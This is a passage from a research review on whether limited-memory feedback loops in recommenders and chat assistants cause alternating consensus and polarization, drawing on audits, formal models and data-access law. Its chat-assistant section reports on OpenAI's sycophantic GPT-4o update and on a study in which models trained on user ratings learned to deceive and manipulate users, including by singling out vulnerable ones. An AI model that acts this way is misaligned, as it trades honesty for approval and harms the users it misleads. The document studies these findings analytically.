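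The audit of X by Milli and colleagues measures exposure and how posts make people feel. It compares the posts X's ranking selected for each user with the posts a chronological timeline would have shown at about the same time. This snapshot can't show whether the ranking favoured divisive posts more or less a month earlier. The more recent audit with AI agents has the same limitation.

### Why an ordinary experiment would miss a cycle

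Comparing randomly assigned groups removes most of the platform-wide change that a cycle would cause. Suppose all of a platform's creators make explainers one month and half of them return to commentary the next. Both groups in the experiment use the same platform, so the change affects both and mostly cancels out.

An experiment may still show some trace of a cycle, because the same treatment can have a different effect in each phase. Suppose commentary makes up 10% of the feed in the first month, 40% in the second and 10% in the third, and researchers remove half of it for the treated group. The monthly reductions are then 5, 20 and 5 percentage points of the feed. If the researchers report only the average reduction of 10 points, readers can't see the swing. Monthly figures would show it, though a news event in the second month could produce the same numbers.

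These experiments also involve too few people to change what the platform learns. X has hundreds of millions of users, so the reactions of 1,256 of them have almost no effect on the next version of its model or on what creators post. To measure how creators respond, researchers would need something like the design Su and colleagues used on a short-video platform, which divided the videos as well as the users.

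The contrast between the 2020 experiments and those on X is consistent with the platforms having been in different phases. But the experiments also differ in platform, year, treatment and length, any of which could explain the contrast. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, which may have changed the ordinary feed that researchers used as the control. Repeating one experiment on one platform every few months would be far more informative than comparing these experiments.

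### Long records from one platform

A cycle should be easier to find in data that cover many years. Garimella and Weber (2017) tracked which accounts 679,000 Twitter users followed, whose posts they shared and which hashtags they used over eight years. Polarization rose by 10% to 20%, depending on the measure. This upward trend counts against large swings lasting several years, at least in these measures of the audience.

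Waller and Anderson (2021) studied 14 years of Reddit comments and found that political activity became sharply more polarized around the 2016 election. New users accounted for a disproportionate share of the change, while existing users rarely became more polarized. The timing matched events outside the site, and the pattern resembles an external shock much more than a feedback loop reaching the end of its memory.

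Neither record shows repeated alternation, and no published multi-year series from a single platform appears to. However, these series measure what users did, not whether competing suppliers offered the same thing. Audiences could have steadily separated while the creators who served them moved together and apart several times.

Measurements taken too far apart can also hide a cycle. If a feed has a 28-day window, and its creators agree for 28 days and then differ for another 28, a full cycle takes eight weeks. Each year would contain about six and a half cycles, so annual averages would be almost flat. Slow cycles are hard to detect for the opposite reason, because even a long record contains few of them. If agreement and divergence each lasted three and a half years, the length of history that worked best for Goodreads readers, a 14-year record would contain only two cycles.

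Platforms also change too much for a long data series to be easy to interpret. For example, a series that spans the date X changed its ranking weights could show creators converging or diverging only because of that change. The most useful record would cover a year or two under the same formula and include weekly counts of what the main creators posted and the dates when each kind of content left the training data. Only the platforms are likely to have all of this.

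## Evidence from chat assistants

Developers rarely publish which data went into each version of a chat assistant. The clearest exception is an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

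OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

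A signal can lose influence in this way without losing any data. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a candid one, while thumbs ratings score it 0.6 points above. If the ratings carry 30% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 points behind. If they carry 50%, it ends up 0.1 points ahead. The model's behaviour reverses when the ratings' weight passes 40%, even though neither signal has changed.

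OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly. It first described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but later described the reward based on those ratings as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

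OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Since user approval had also helped to train the model, it was a poor check on whether the model was fit for release.

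Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over a model's personality even when users in a trial liked the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. OpenAI had promised in its first account to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A permanent sycophancy test would be a regression test for tone, which would make forgetting less likely.

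### Complaints in both directions

When GPT‑5 arrived in August 2025, users found it too cold. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* describes complaints about clinical responses, and Newswav's *ChatGPT will now compliment you after users rebelled* reports that OpenAI let people switch back to GPT‑4o. On August 15, OpenAI announced a warmer GPT‑5 that would use small touches such as "Good question". Its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement reproduced in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025). The change annoyed other people, including a customer in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* who was about to build GPT‑5 into a product and complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in responses.

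In November, GPT‑5.1 came with a more conversational style and eight preset personalities. GPT‑5.2 kept the warmer tone in December, according to the release note copied in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025). But The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that an update on February 10 gave GPT‑5.2 Instant a more measured tone.

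Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant and conceded that its predecessor could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions (quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the new version as a direct response to user feedback.

Later entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mostly concern new features. On July 6, OpenAI introduced a new fallback model, which takes over when users reach their limits, and promised that its tone would be better calibrated. On July 15, OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 characters to 5,000, which gave them more room to specify the tone they wanted.

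Consensus and polarization describe how competing suppliers compare, but these swings in ChatGPT's warmth all took place at one company. They would count as evidence of a polarization cycle only if rivals' assistants had moved apart from ChatGPT and back again over the same period.

The cause also doesn't seem to fit a forgetting cycle. At each turn, OpenAI responded to complaints about the version people were using. Such corrections can overshoot, as the navigation app's forecasts do, even if the company keeps every rating it has received.

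Users also disagree. If some want a warmer assistant and others a cooler one, any default will disappoint some of them, and the loudest complaints after each update may come from those who preferred the previous tone. The underlying model changed several times as well, so a new tone could be a side effect of other training.

To attribute the return of warmth in August 2025 to forgetting, a researcher would have to show that evidence against flattery had dropped out of the training data and that OpenAI would otherwise have kept GPT‑5 cooler. Neither is in OpenAI's published accounts. The company was also testing for sycophancy when it made the change, so it had evidently not forgotten the problem. A forgetting cycle with little noise and a fixed memory window would also produce consensus phases of equal length, but GPT‑5's original tone lasted less than a month before OpenAI adjusted it, and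 about six months passed between the warmer version and the more measured one.

### What approval teaches an assistant

The GPT‑4o episode fits earlier experiments. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people choosing between pairs of answers tended to favour those that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

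In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Additional safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

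A trial like OpenAI's could easily miss this kind of targeting. In a trial with 1,000 users, 2% is only 20 people, and their high ratings would raise the new version's average. The result also concerns what different users see, so it is closer to personalization than to a split between suppliers. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real ratings would have the same effect.

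None of these results suggests that training on approval causes alternation by itself. If people consistently rate flattery above candour, new ratings will keep favouring flattery, and competing companies may all settle on it. A developer will reverse course, as OpenAI did, only after it notices harm that the ratings do not measure.

### Agreeable assistants and users' opinions

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the one that challenged them highly biased.

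Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts caused the change in extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Adding "Good question" to an answer may therefore affect political opinions much less than changing which facts the answer includes. For the same reason, ChatGPT's changes in tone are poor evidence that its influence on users' politics rose and fell.

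In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic assistant made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

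Conversation with an assistant can also weaken extreme beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. A model then generated counterarguments to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Because the study measured belief in conspiracy theories, it is indirect evidence about political polarization.

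*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system that collected people's written opinions on a divisive issue, drafted a statement for the group and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

The direction of the effect thus depends on what the developer instructs or trains the assistant to do. If assistants in general alternated between one-sided and challenging answers, users' certainty could rise and fall accordingly. But as in the YouTube experiments, the researchers chose what participants saw and did not retrain the system on participants' reactions, so there was no feedback loop.

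### Beliefs that gain weight with age

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant and its users influence each other's beliefs. It defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persist while alternatives fade or disappear. In its model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a tax, and makes a noisy private observation of it each round. The assistant combines its users' current beliefs with its own evidence and reports the result, which the users then combine with their own observations.

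The trouble is double counting. Users treat the assistant's report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. The assistant makes the same mistake when it learns from users whom it has influenced. Let λ₁ be how much the assistant trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the assistant, where 1 means as much as one's own belief. With N − 1 users, the strength of the loop is

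g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If g is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If g is greater than 1, the group almost surely fails to reach the truth, and in simulations it became confident in a false value.

The reason becomes clear from how often an old observation counts. After k trips from users to the assistant and back, an observation counts

1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ

times in the users' average belief. With g at 0.9, this total never exceeds 10, so new observations eventually outweigh the old ones. With g at 1.1, an observation that has made 50 trips counts almost 1,300 times, while a new one counts once. Early accidents therefore dominate everything that people learn later.

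This is nearly the opposite of the Levy–Razin model, in which old evidence counts fully until it leaves the memory window. Forgetting could even help here. If beliefs lost a tenth of their weight on each trip, a g of 1.1 would fall to 0.99, just below the threshold.

Whether real assistants exceed the threshold depends heavily on λ₁. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, it is met if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. But they also note that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If an assistant did the same and gave each of its N − 1 users a trust of 1/(N − 1), g would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the assistant more than themselves, regardless of the number of users.

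Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT‑4.1‑Nano, beliefs taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority that read all their beliefs and broadcast a summary. The 100 copies then updated their beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. A larger model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the copies' beliefs converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the Supreme Court earlier, beliefs started in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

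The agents ended up with extreme views but agreed with each other, so extreme views alone are not a sign of polarization. Since the same model simulated both the users and the authority, the result may partly reflect that model's biases. Real people also encounter evidence outside the conversation, and Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include it.

### The break in WildChat messages

In the same paper, Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use. They used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the root. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

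The diversity measure is based on how far up the tree one must go to find a branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if pairs typically meet only at the root. It is 0.5 if the smallest branch they share typically contains 100 concepts, because the scale is logarithmic. It is 0 if everyone mentions the same concept.

Over the whole year, this diversity fell in messages to GPT‑4 but rose in messages to GPT‑3.5. The dates on which the website switched to a new version of either model provide a more interesting test. If new versions feed users' ideas back to them, the trend in diversity should turn downwards at each switch. It did at all three switches with enough data, and each change was statistically significant on the main measure. For the last GPT‑3.5 switch, the result was weak on some other measures, and on one the estimate went the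 other way.

A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, language and time. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The difference on the main measure was not quite significant (p = .07).

Several things other than a feedback loop could explain the break:

- A new version may affect users without having learned anything from them. If it gives narrower answers, people may ask narrower follow-up questions. This would be influence in one direction, and the conversations alone cannot separate it from a loop.
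- Users may have brought different tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people divided their work between GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5, and an update to either could change that division.
- An outside event may have coincided with an update. The method assumes that other influences change smoothly, which an election campaign or the start of a school term may not do. Two of the three new versions also carry the same January date in their names, so a single event could have affected both if the website adopted them at about the same time.
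- The new versions may not have learned from the relevant conversations at all. The analysis assumes that OpenAI trained them on new human data and that WildChat messages resemble those of ChatGPT's users in general.

The per-user analysis makes it less likely that a change in the mix of users fully explains the drops, but it has little bearing on the other possible explanations. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. They propose randomized experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

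### Sameness, side groups and a cycle of opting out

An assistant can make people's work more alike even if it understands their tastes perfectly. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) show this in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, where users know what they want but find it tiresome to explain. Each user prefers a point on some scale, such as the political slant of an article. She can accept the assistant's default, spend effort on instructions, or do the work herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

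The assistant's output is a weighted average of the user's instruction and its default:

output = w × instruction + (1 − w) × default, with w = v/(v + u).

Here v is the variance of preferences in the assistant's training data, and u is the variance of the error in the user's instructions. Suppose the default is 0 and a user wants 2. If v is 1 and u is 0.25, w is 0.8 and she gets 1.6 on average. If the next assistant is trained on more uniform work, so that v falls to 0.25, the same instructions get her only 1.0 on average. To get 1.6 again, she would have to halve the typical error in her instructions.

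She may decide that this is too much effort and accept something blander, which makes the next round of training data more uniform still. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant and no preference lies beyond some limit, all outputs eventually become identical. The outcome depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. If preferences have no limit but a finite variance, outputs cannot become identical in a finite number of rounds, though their variety may still shrink towards zero.

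Outputs can gather around a few other options on the way. In the simulations, more than 60% of outputs were exactly at the default in every round, but the rest formed peaks on either side of it. Once a peak existed, the assistant pulled users with nearby tastes towards it. This resembles a split between a mainstream and smaller camps, although all the outputs come from one assistant rather than from competing suppliers.

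The model produces a cycle once people can work without the assistant. As the assistant's outputs become more uniform, people with the most unusual tastes stop using it. Their own work adds variety to the next round of training data, so the assistant serves unusual tastes better and these people return. Variety then begins to shrink again. In one simulation, users left only if their tastes were more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. At most about 0.16% of a normally distributed population is that unusual, but this small group was enough to restore variety within a couple of rounds.

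This is the closest thing to a forgetting cycle in the research on assistants. Each new version learns only from the latest round of outputs, so the assistant loses unusual tastes once they disappear from people's work. That loss drives some people away, and those people then restore the lost tastes. Each phase brings about its own end without any outside event.

But here the variety of people's work alternates, and no rival supplier is involved. The people who leave somewhat resemble party R, since they restore something the learner has lost. However, they leave because the assistant serves them badly, whereas party R returns to its favourite policy when voters can no longer tell how bad it is.

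The cycle also occurs only under particular conditions. If working alone becomes much harder as tastes become more unusual, the users with the most unusual tastes never leave the assistant, and variety settles at a low level. Variety settles at a high level if working alone becomes easier quickly enough, because those users never come back. The theorem guarantees only that some variety survives, and the evidence for the cycle comes from simulation. Castro and colleagues also assume that all the work people do alone enters the next training set. Since each round is a new generation of the assistant, even a cycle of a few rounds could last for years.

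### Which pattern has evidence behind it

| Prediction | What researchers should observe | Evidence from assistants in use |
|---|---|---|
| Growing sameness | Users' ideas and work become steadily more alike | Lower diversity in some WildChat messages after updates |
| Lasting division | Assistants, or groups of users, move apart and stay apart | Grok differed from other assistants in 2026 tests, but no long series exists |
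| Alternation | They move apart and come back together repeatedly | None between suppliers; ChatGPT's tone changed after complaints |

The only direct evidence from real use over time is for growing sameness, and it is weak. Experiments support part of the mechanism. Castro and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that help from AI could make short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. This effect came from using an assistant once, without any retraining.

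Users can also become more alike and more divided at the same time. If two assistants with different slants each made their own users more alike, diversity would fall within each group while the groups moved apart. A study of one assistant would detect only the fall in diversity. WildChat covers a single company's models, with no more than two version changes in each family, so it could not have revealed any repeated alternation between suppliers.

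## Changes that would damp the cycles or show that memory is not the cause

Existing records are too short or incomplete to reveal a forgetting cycle, so an operator would have to change the system to find out whether one exists. If lost data makes suppliers alternate, each remedy should change that pattern in a particular way, and trying a remedy would therefore also test the explanation.

### What each remedy should do

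The most direct test is to lengthen the memory window. In Levy and Razin's low-noise simulations, doubling the window from 5 periods to 10 lengthened the average consensus phase from 4.69 periods to 9.22. Noise weakens this effect. The same doubling lengthened the phase by 72% when σ was 1.2 and by 53% when it was 2.5, so an operator who doubled the window and saw agreement last only 50% longer could not rule out forgetting as the cause. If agreement lasted no longer than before, the data in that window would be a poor explanation for the cycle.

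However, a longer window also brings in staler data and smooths out overshoot. Deleting a single record avoids both problems. Suppose a feed has a five-period window, commentary last appeared in period 0, and creators have agreed on explainers since. If the operator deletes the data on commentary after period 2, creators should diverge in period 3 instead of period 6. If the operator copies that data forward just before it expires, creators should keep agreeing.

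Steady exploration should end the cycle, because each new window then contains the comparison. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2023) shows that if a learner makes its planned trials less and less often, a sliding window eventually contains none, and the learner can miss an improvement in the option it neglects. The paper proposes restarting the schedule of trials once per window. A feed with a 28-day window that tested commentary for one day each quarter would lack the comparison for about two months out of three.

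Agreement should last longer when competition for users is stronger. A platform could strengthen competition by paying creators more per view, which raises α, the value of winning users. In the low-noise example, agreement lasts exactly K periods for any α below 1 and forever for any α above 1. Its length increases more gradually if users' memories differ. With the earlier mix of people who remember 3, 10 or 100 periods, agreement lasts 3 periods when α is 0.25, 10 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.8.

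Regularization, the penalty on large predictions that Hardt uses to control feedback, should damp overshoot but not restore a lost comparison between formats. Suppose the penalty divides every estimate by 1.3. While the data covers both formats, the measured gap is 0.77 instead of 1, still above 2/3, the threshold below which creators polarize. When commentary drops out, the gap falls to about 0.4 and creators diverge as before. If creators respond to the size of the gap, a heavier penalty would make things worse, because dividing by more than 1.5 would push the gap below the threshold even with full data, and creators would never agree.

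### Why long memory can preserve mistakes

Proposition 4 in Levy and Razin's paper shows that when outcomes are noisy and the memory window grows without limit, polarization becomes vanishingly rare, but the worse policy remains in force for a positive share of the time.

The proof of the polarization result resembles the one for unlimited memory. If the parties kept diverging for a fixed share of the time however long voters remembered, a very long window would contain many outcomes of both policies, and voters would see roughly the true gap, which is large enough to make the parties agree.

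The proof in Levy and Razin's online appendix stops there. For the claim about the worse policy, they rely on the argument that voters who never forget can still settle on the wrong policy after a run of bad luck. This can happen with a finite window too. Suppose voters need eight periods of polarization on average to form a firm view, and that view is wrong one time in ten. Neither number depends much on K if the window is long. Once the parties agree, voters see only one policy, so a mistaken agreement lasts about K periods, as a correct one does.

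| K | Time spent polarized | Time spent agreeing on the worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 9.9% |

In this illustration, longer memory nearly eliminates polarization but makes each mistake last longer. If a feed kept clicks for years, one month in which explainers got few clicks by chance could lead it to show fewer of them for years.

A learner that explores still faces a trade-off in how many past results to use. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies a learner that sees only the result of the option it chooses, uses only results from a recent window, and gives a bonus to options it has seldom tried. If the window is short, the learner must keep relearning which option is best, but if it is long, outdated results can keep the learner choosing the wrong option for a time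 that grows with the window.

They prove that no window length avoids both problems. Even if the options change at most once, the learner's worst-case loss over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Another known method keeps the loss close to T^(1/2). If T grows a thousandfold, T^(2/3) grows 100-fold and T^(1/2) about 32-fold. But the windowed learner would be unlikely to produce a forgetting cycle, because it immediately retries any option that has dropped out of its window.

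### When forgetful voters do better

In Proposition 5, policy l always has the same value, while policy r is worse than l in state a and better in state b. In each period, the state is redrawn with small probability λ, and the new state is a with probability π. Nobody can detect a redraw while l is in force.

Suppose l is worth 3.5, and r is worth 1.2 in state a and 4.5 in state b. Let π be 0.5, let redraws occur once every 1,000 periods on average, and keep the threshold at 2/3. Outcomes have almost no noise, so one trial of r reveals the state.

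Consider first voters who never forget and who know that redraws happen. They have seen that the state is a, so both parties offer l. After t periods, the probability of at least one redraw is φ(t) = 1 − (1 − λ)^t. If there has been no redraw, l is better by 2.3. If there has been one, r is worth 2.85 on average, so l is better by 0.65. The gap voters believe in is therefore

D(t) = 0.65·φ(t) + 2.3·(1 − φ(t)).

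This falls below 2/3 only when φ reaches about 99%, after about 4,600 periods. By then voters are almost sure that a redraw has happened, and r is about as likely as l to be the better policy. But l still looks slightly better on average, so the parties have not diverged. In the long run, the worse policy is in force about 32% of the time.

Voters who remember five periods and don't know that the state can change fall back on their starting guess of 2.85 for r after five periods of l. The gap is 0.65, so the parties diverge. Party R wins 17.5% of these elections, so r is tried within about six periods on average. If the state is still a, the trial causes one bad period in about eleven. If the state is b, both parties switch to r and keep offering it until the state changes back. These voters have the worse policy about 5% of the time.

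Levy and Razin show that when redraws are very rare, forgetful voters spend less than 1/K of the time under the worse policy. The other voters' share can come arbitrarily close to 1 − π for suitable policy values, so the proposition requires K to be greater than 1/(1 − π), which is 2 in this example.

The advantage depends heavily on those values. If r is worth 2.5 in state a and 4.3 in state b, voters who never forget diverge after about 460 periods. They have the worse policy about 6% of the time, compared with 7% for the forgetful voters. The proposition therefore shows that forgetting can help, not that it usually does. *The value of (bounded) memory in a changing world* (Monte and Said, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, where extra memory can be worthless, or even harmful if the decision maker cannot ignore it.

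### Exploring on purpose

Neither group of voters in Proposition 5 tries r deliberately. Suppose a planner with perfect memory tries r once every m periods while l is in force. In state a, these trials put the worse policy in force 1/m of the time. Changes to state b occur once every 2,000 periods on average and go unnoticed for about m/2 periods, which adds about m/4,000. The total is lowest when m is about 63, and the worse policy is then in force about 1.6% of the time overall. That is less than a third of the forgetful voters' share, and the parties never need to polarize. A feed could do better than this planner by testing commentary on a small share of its users.

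Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine planned trials with forgetting. With two options and 2% of rounds set aside for trials, their method tries each option once at the start of every 100 rounds. If a detector finds a change in either option's results, the learner discards all its data and starts again. The worst-case loss comes close to the theoretical minimum if changes are far enough apart to detect. The planned trials are necessary because a good learner soon rarely chooses the losing options, so without the trials it would be slow to notice if one improved.

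The main difficulty is deciding how much to explore. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes amounts of exploration that grow with the square root of the number of changes, but an operator rarely knows that number in advance. It also cites a method that skips the planned trials when all options change at once, because the change can then be detected from the option in use. This method would fail in the Proposition 5 example, where l never changes.

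### A sandbox study

A simulation can run all of these tests in an afternoon. Levy and Razin's replication package is a good starting point, once someone has checked the odds it uses for polarized elections.

The basic setup has two suppliers, one favouring explainers and the other commentary, and one learner that averages the results in its memory window. Explainers are worth 3.5 and commentary 2.5, and the starting guess of 3 and threshold of 2/3 are the same as before. The noise should be very small at first (σ of about 0.05), so that one look at a format nearly reveals its value. The researcher runs the system with windows of 5 and 10 periods, each with exploration off and on. When exploration is on, the learner also tries the missing format on a few users every period.

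Users' tastes should stay fixed in the sandbox, because users can forget too. In Khritankov and Pilkevich's simulations, interests still drifted under random noise, but the drift stayed within bounds when users occasionally lost interest in an item and started afresh. If the sandbox allowed this, the effects of users' forgetting could not be separated from those of the learner's forgetting.

Two comparison systems show alternation from other causes. In the noise-only system, suppliers switch at random. Each period, an agreement has a 1 in 5 chance of ending and a disagreement has a 1 in 4 chance, so the phases have the same average lengths as in the forgetting cycle with K = 5. In the overshoot-only system, both formats are always in the data, and promotion lowers the outcome with a strength of β = −6 in Hardt's equation. The researcher must cap the predictions to stop them from growing without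 limit.

| System | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 5 with exploration | K = 5 with estimates divided by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Agree for 5 periods, differ for about 4 | Agree for 10, differ for about 4 | Agree permanently | Cycle continues |
| Noise only | Phases of irregular length | No change | No change | No change |
| Overshoot only | Swings of about 6 periods | Swings halve about every 60 periods | Little change | Swings die out |

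The spread of phase lengths matters as much as their average. Every agreement in the forgetting system lasts five periods when K is 5, while only about 8% of agreements in the noise-only system last exactly five.

For every period, the researcher should log:

- what each supplier offered and which one won
- the learner's estimate for each format
- how many results for each format are in the window, and the age of the oldest
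- every trial made for exploration
- the random shocks, so that others can repeat the run.

These logs show whether suppliers diverge just after the last comparison leaves the window or at some other time.

The cycle is guaranteed when the threshold rule is written into the program, so if it didn't appear, that would only mean the code had a bug. An informative version replaces the average with a real ranking model, retrained each period from the same checkpoint, and replaces the suppliers with learning programs. These programs are rewarded for views, get a bonus for using their favourite format, and are not told the threshold.

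Three results in this version would refute the claim that forgetting causes the alternation:

- Suppliers regularly diverge while the model still ranks the formats correctly by a wide margin.
- They keep alternating when exploration keeps the comparison accurate.
- In low-noise runs, neither doubling the window nor deleting the comparison early changes when they diverge.

If the model kept ranking explainers well above commentary long after commentary left its data, suppliers would never diverge and no cycle would form. That result would be just as damaging to the broader hypothesis. Success in the sandbox would show that the cycle can occur in a trained recommender, but not that it occurs on any platform.

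### How long a field test would take

The worked example's cycle lasts about nine periods when K is 5, so ten cycles take about 90 periods. If suppliers can react after every retraining, that is about 90 days with daily retraining, 21 months with weekly retraining and seven and a half years with monthly retraining. Levy and Razin's simulated figures imply a shorter cycle of about 6.4 periods, but ten cycles would still take more than five years with monthly retraining.

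Testing a longer window takes more time. Ten further cycles with K = 10 add 140 periods, bringing the total to 230, which is about 19 years of monthly retraining. On a feed that retrains daily with a 28-day window, K is 28, so one cycle takes about 32 days and ten take about ten and a half months.

Noise also makes the effect of memory harder to detect. In the simulations with σ at 1.2, doubling K from 5 to 10 lengthened the average consensus phase by about 3.1 periods. The two averages are reported with figures of 0.92 and 2.17, which appear to be standard deviations between runs of 100 periods. If so, the difference is only about 1.3 times the combined spread, and comparing one record at each setting could easily mislead. Averaging over ten independent pairs of records would raise the ratio to about four. A company such as Wolt, which retrains in each of 30 countries, could collect these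 pairs at the same time by giving some countries a longer window than others, as long as suppliers in different countries act separately.

A system is also unlikely to stay the same for long enough. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, warns that an audit of a recommender may be out of date a few months later. She cites a compliance audit of TikTok whose auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the period under review.

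### What outsiders could obtain

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to this data. Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, covers data anyone can see on the service. Article 40(4), which came fully into effect only in October 2025, covers non-public data, which researchers must request through a national regulator.

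| Data needed | Purpose | Current EU route |
|---|---|---|
| Dated posts from competing creators | To identify phases of agreement and divergence | Article 40(12) |
| What the feed showed to users | To see whether the comparison stayed in the data | Partly Article 40(12), otherwise 40(4) |
| Age limits and weights for training data | To establish the memory window | Article 40(4), if a regulator agrees |
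| Amount and content of exploration | To check whether the comparison could be lost | Article 40(4), if a regulator agrees |
| Dates of changes to models and ranking weights | To rule out other causes | Company announcements, otherwise Article 40(4) |
| Predictions for formats missing from the data | To test forgetting directly | Article 40(4), if a regulator agrees |

Even the public data has gaps. Stravato Emes reports that research interfaces leave out about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. In audits, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks. Reconstructing a cycle afterwards could miss a large part of one supplier's output, so researchers need to collect posts as they appear.

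Access can also require a legal fight. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the European Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one organization access to public data until the end of June. That is about 19 weeks, long enough to observe ten nine-day cycles but only about half of a nine-month cycle. In July, the Commission accepted X's promises to allow scraping, speed up vetting and provide free access through its API. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cautions that nobody will know whether X has kept these promises until researchers apply.

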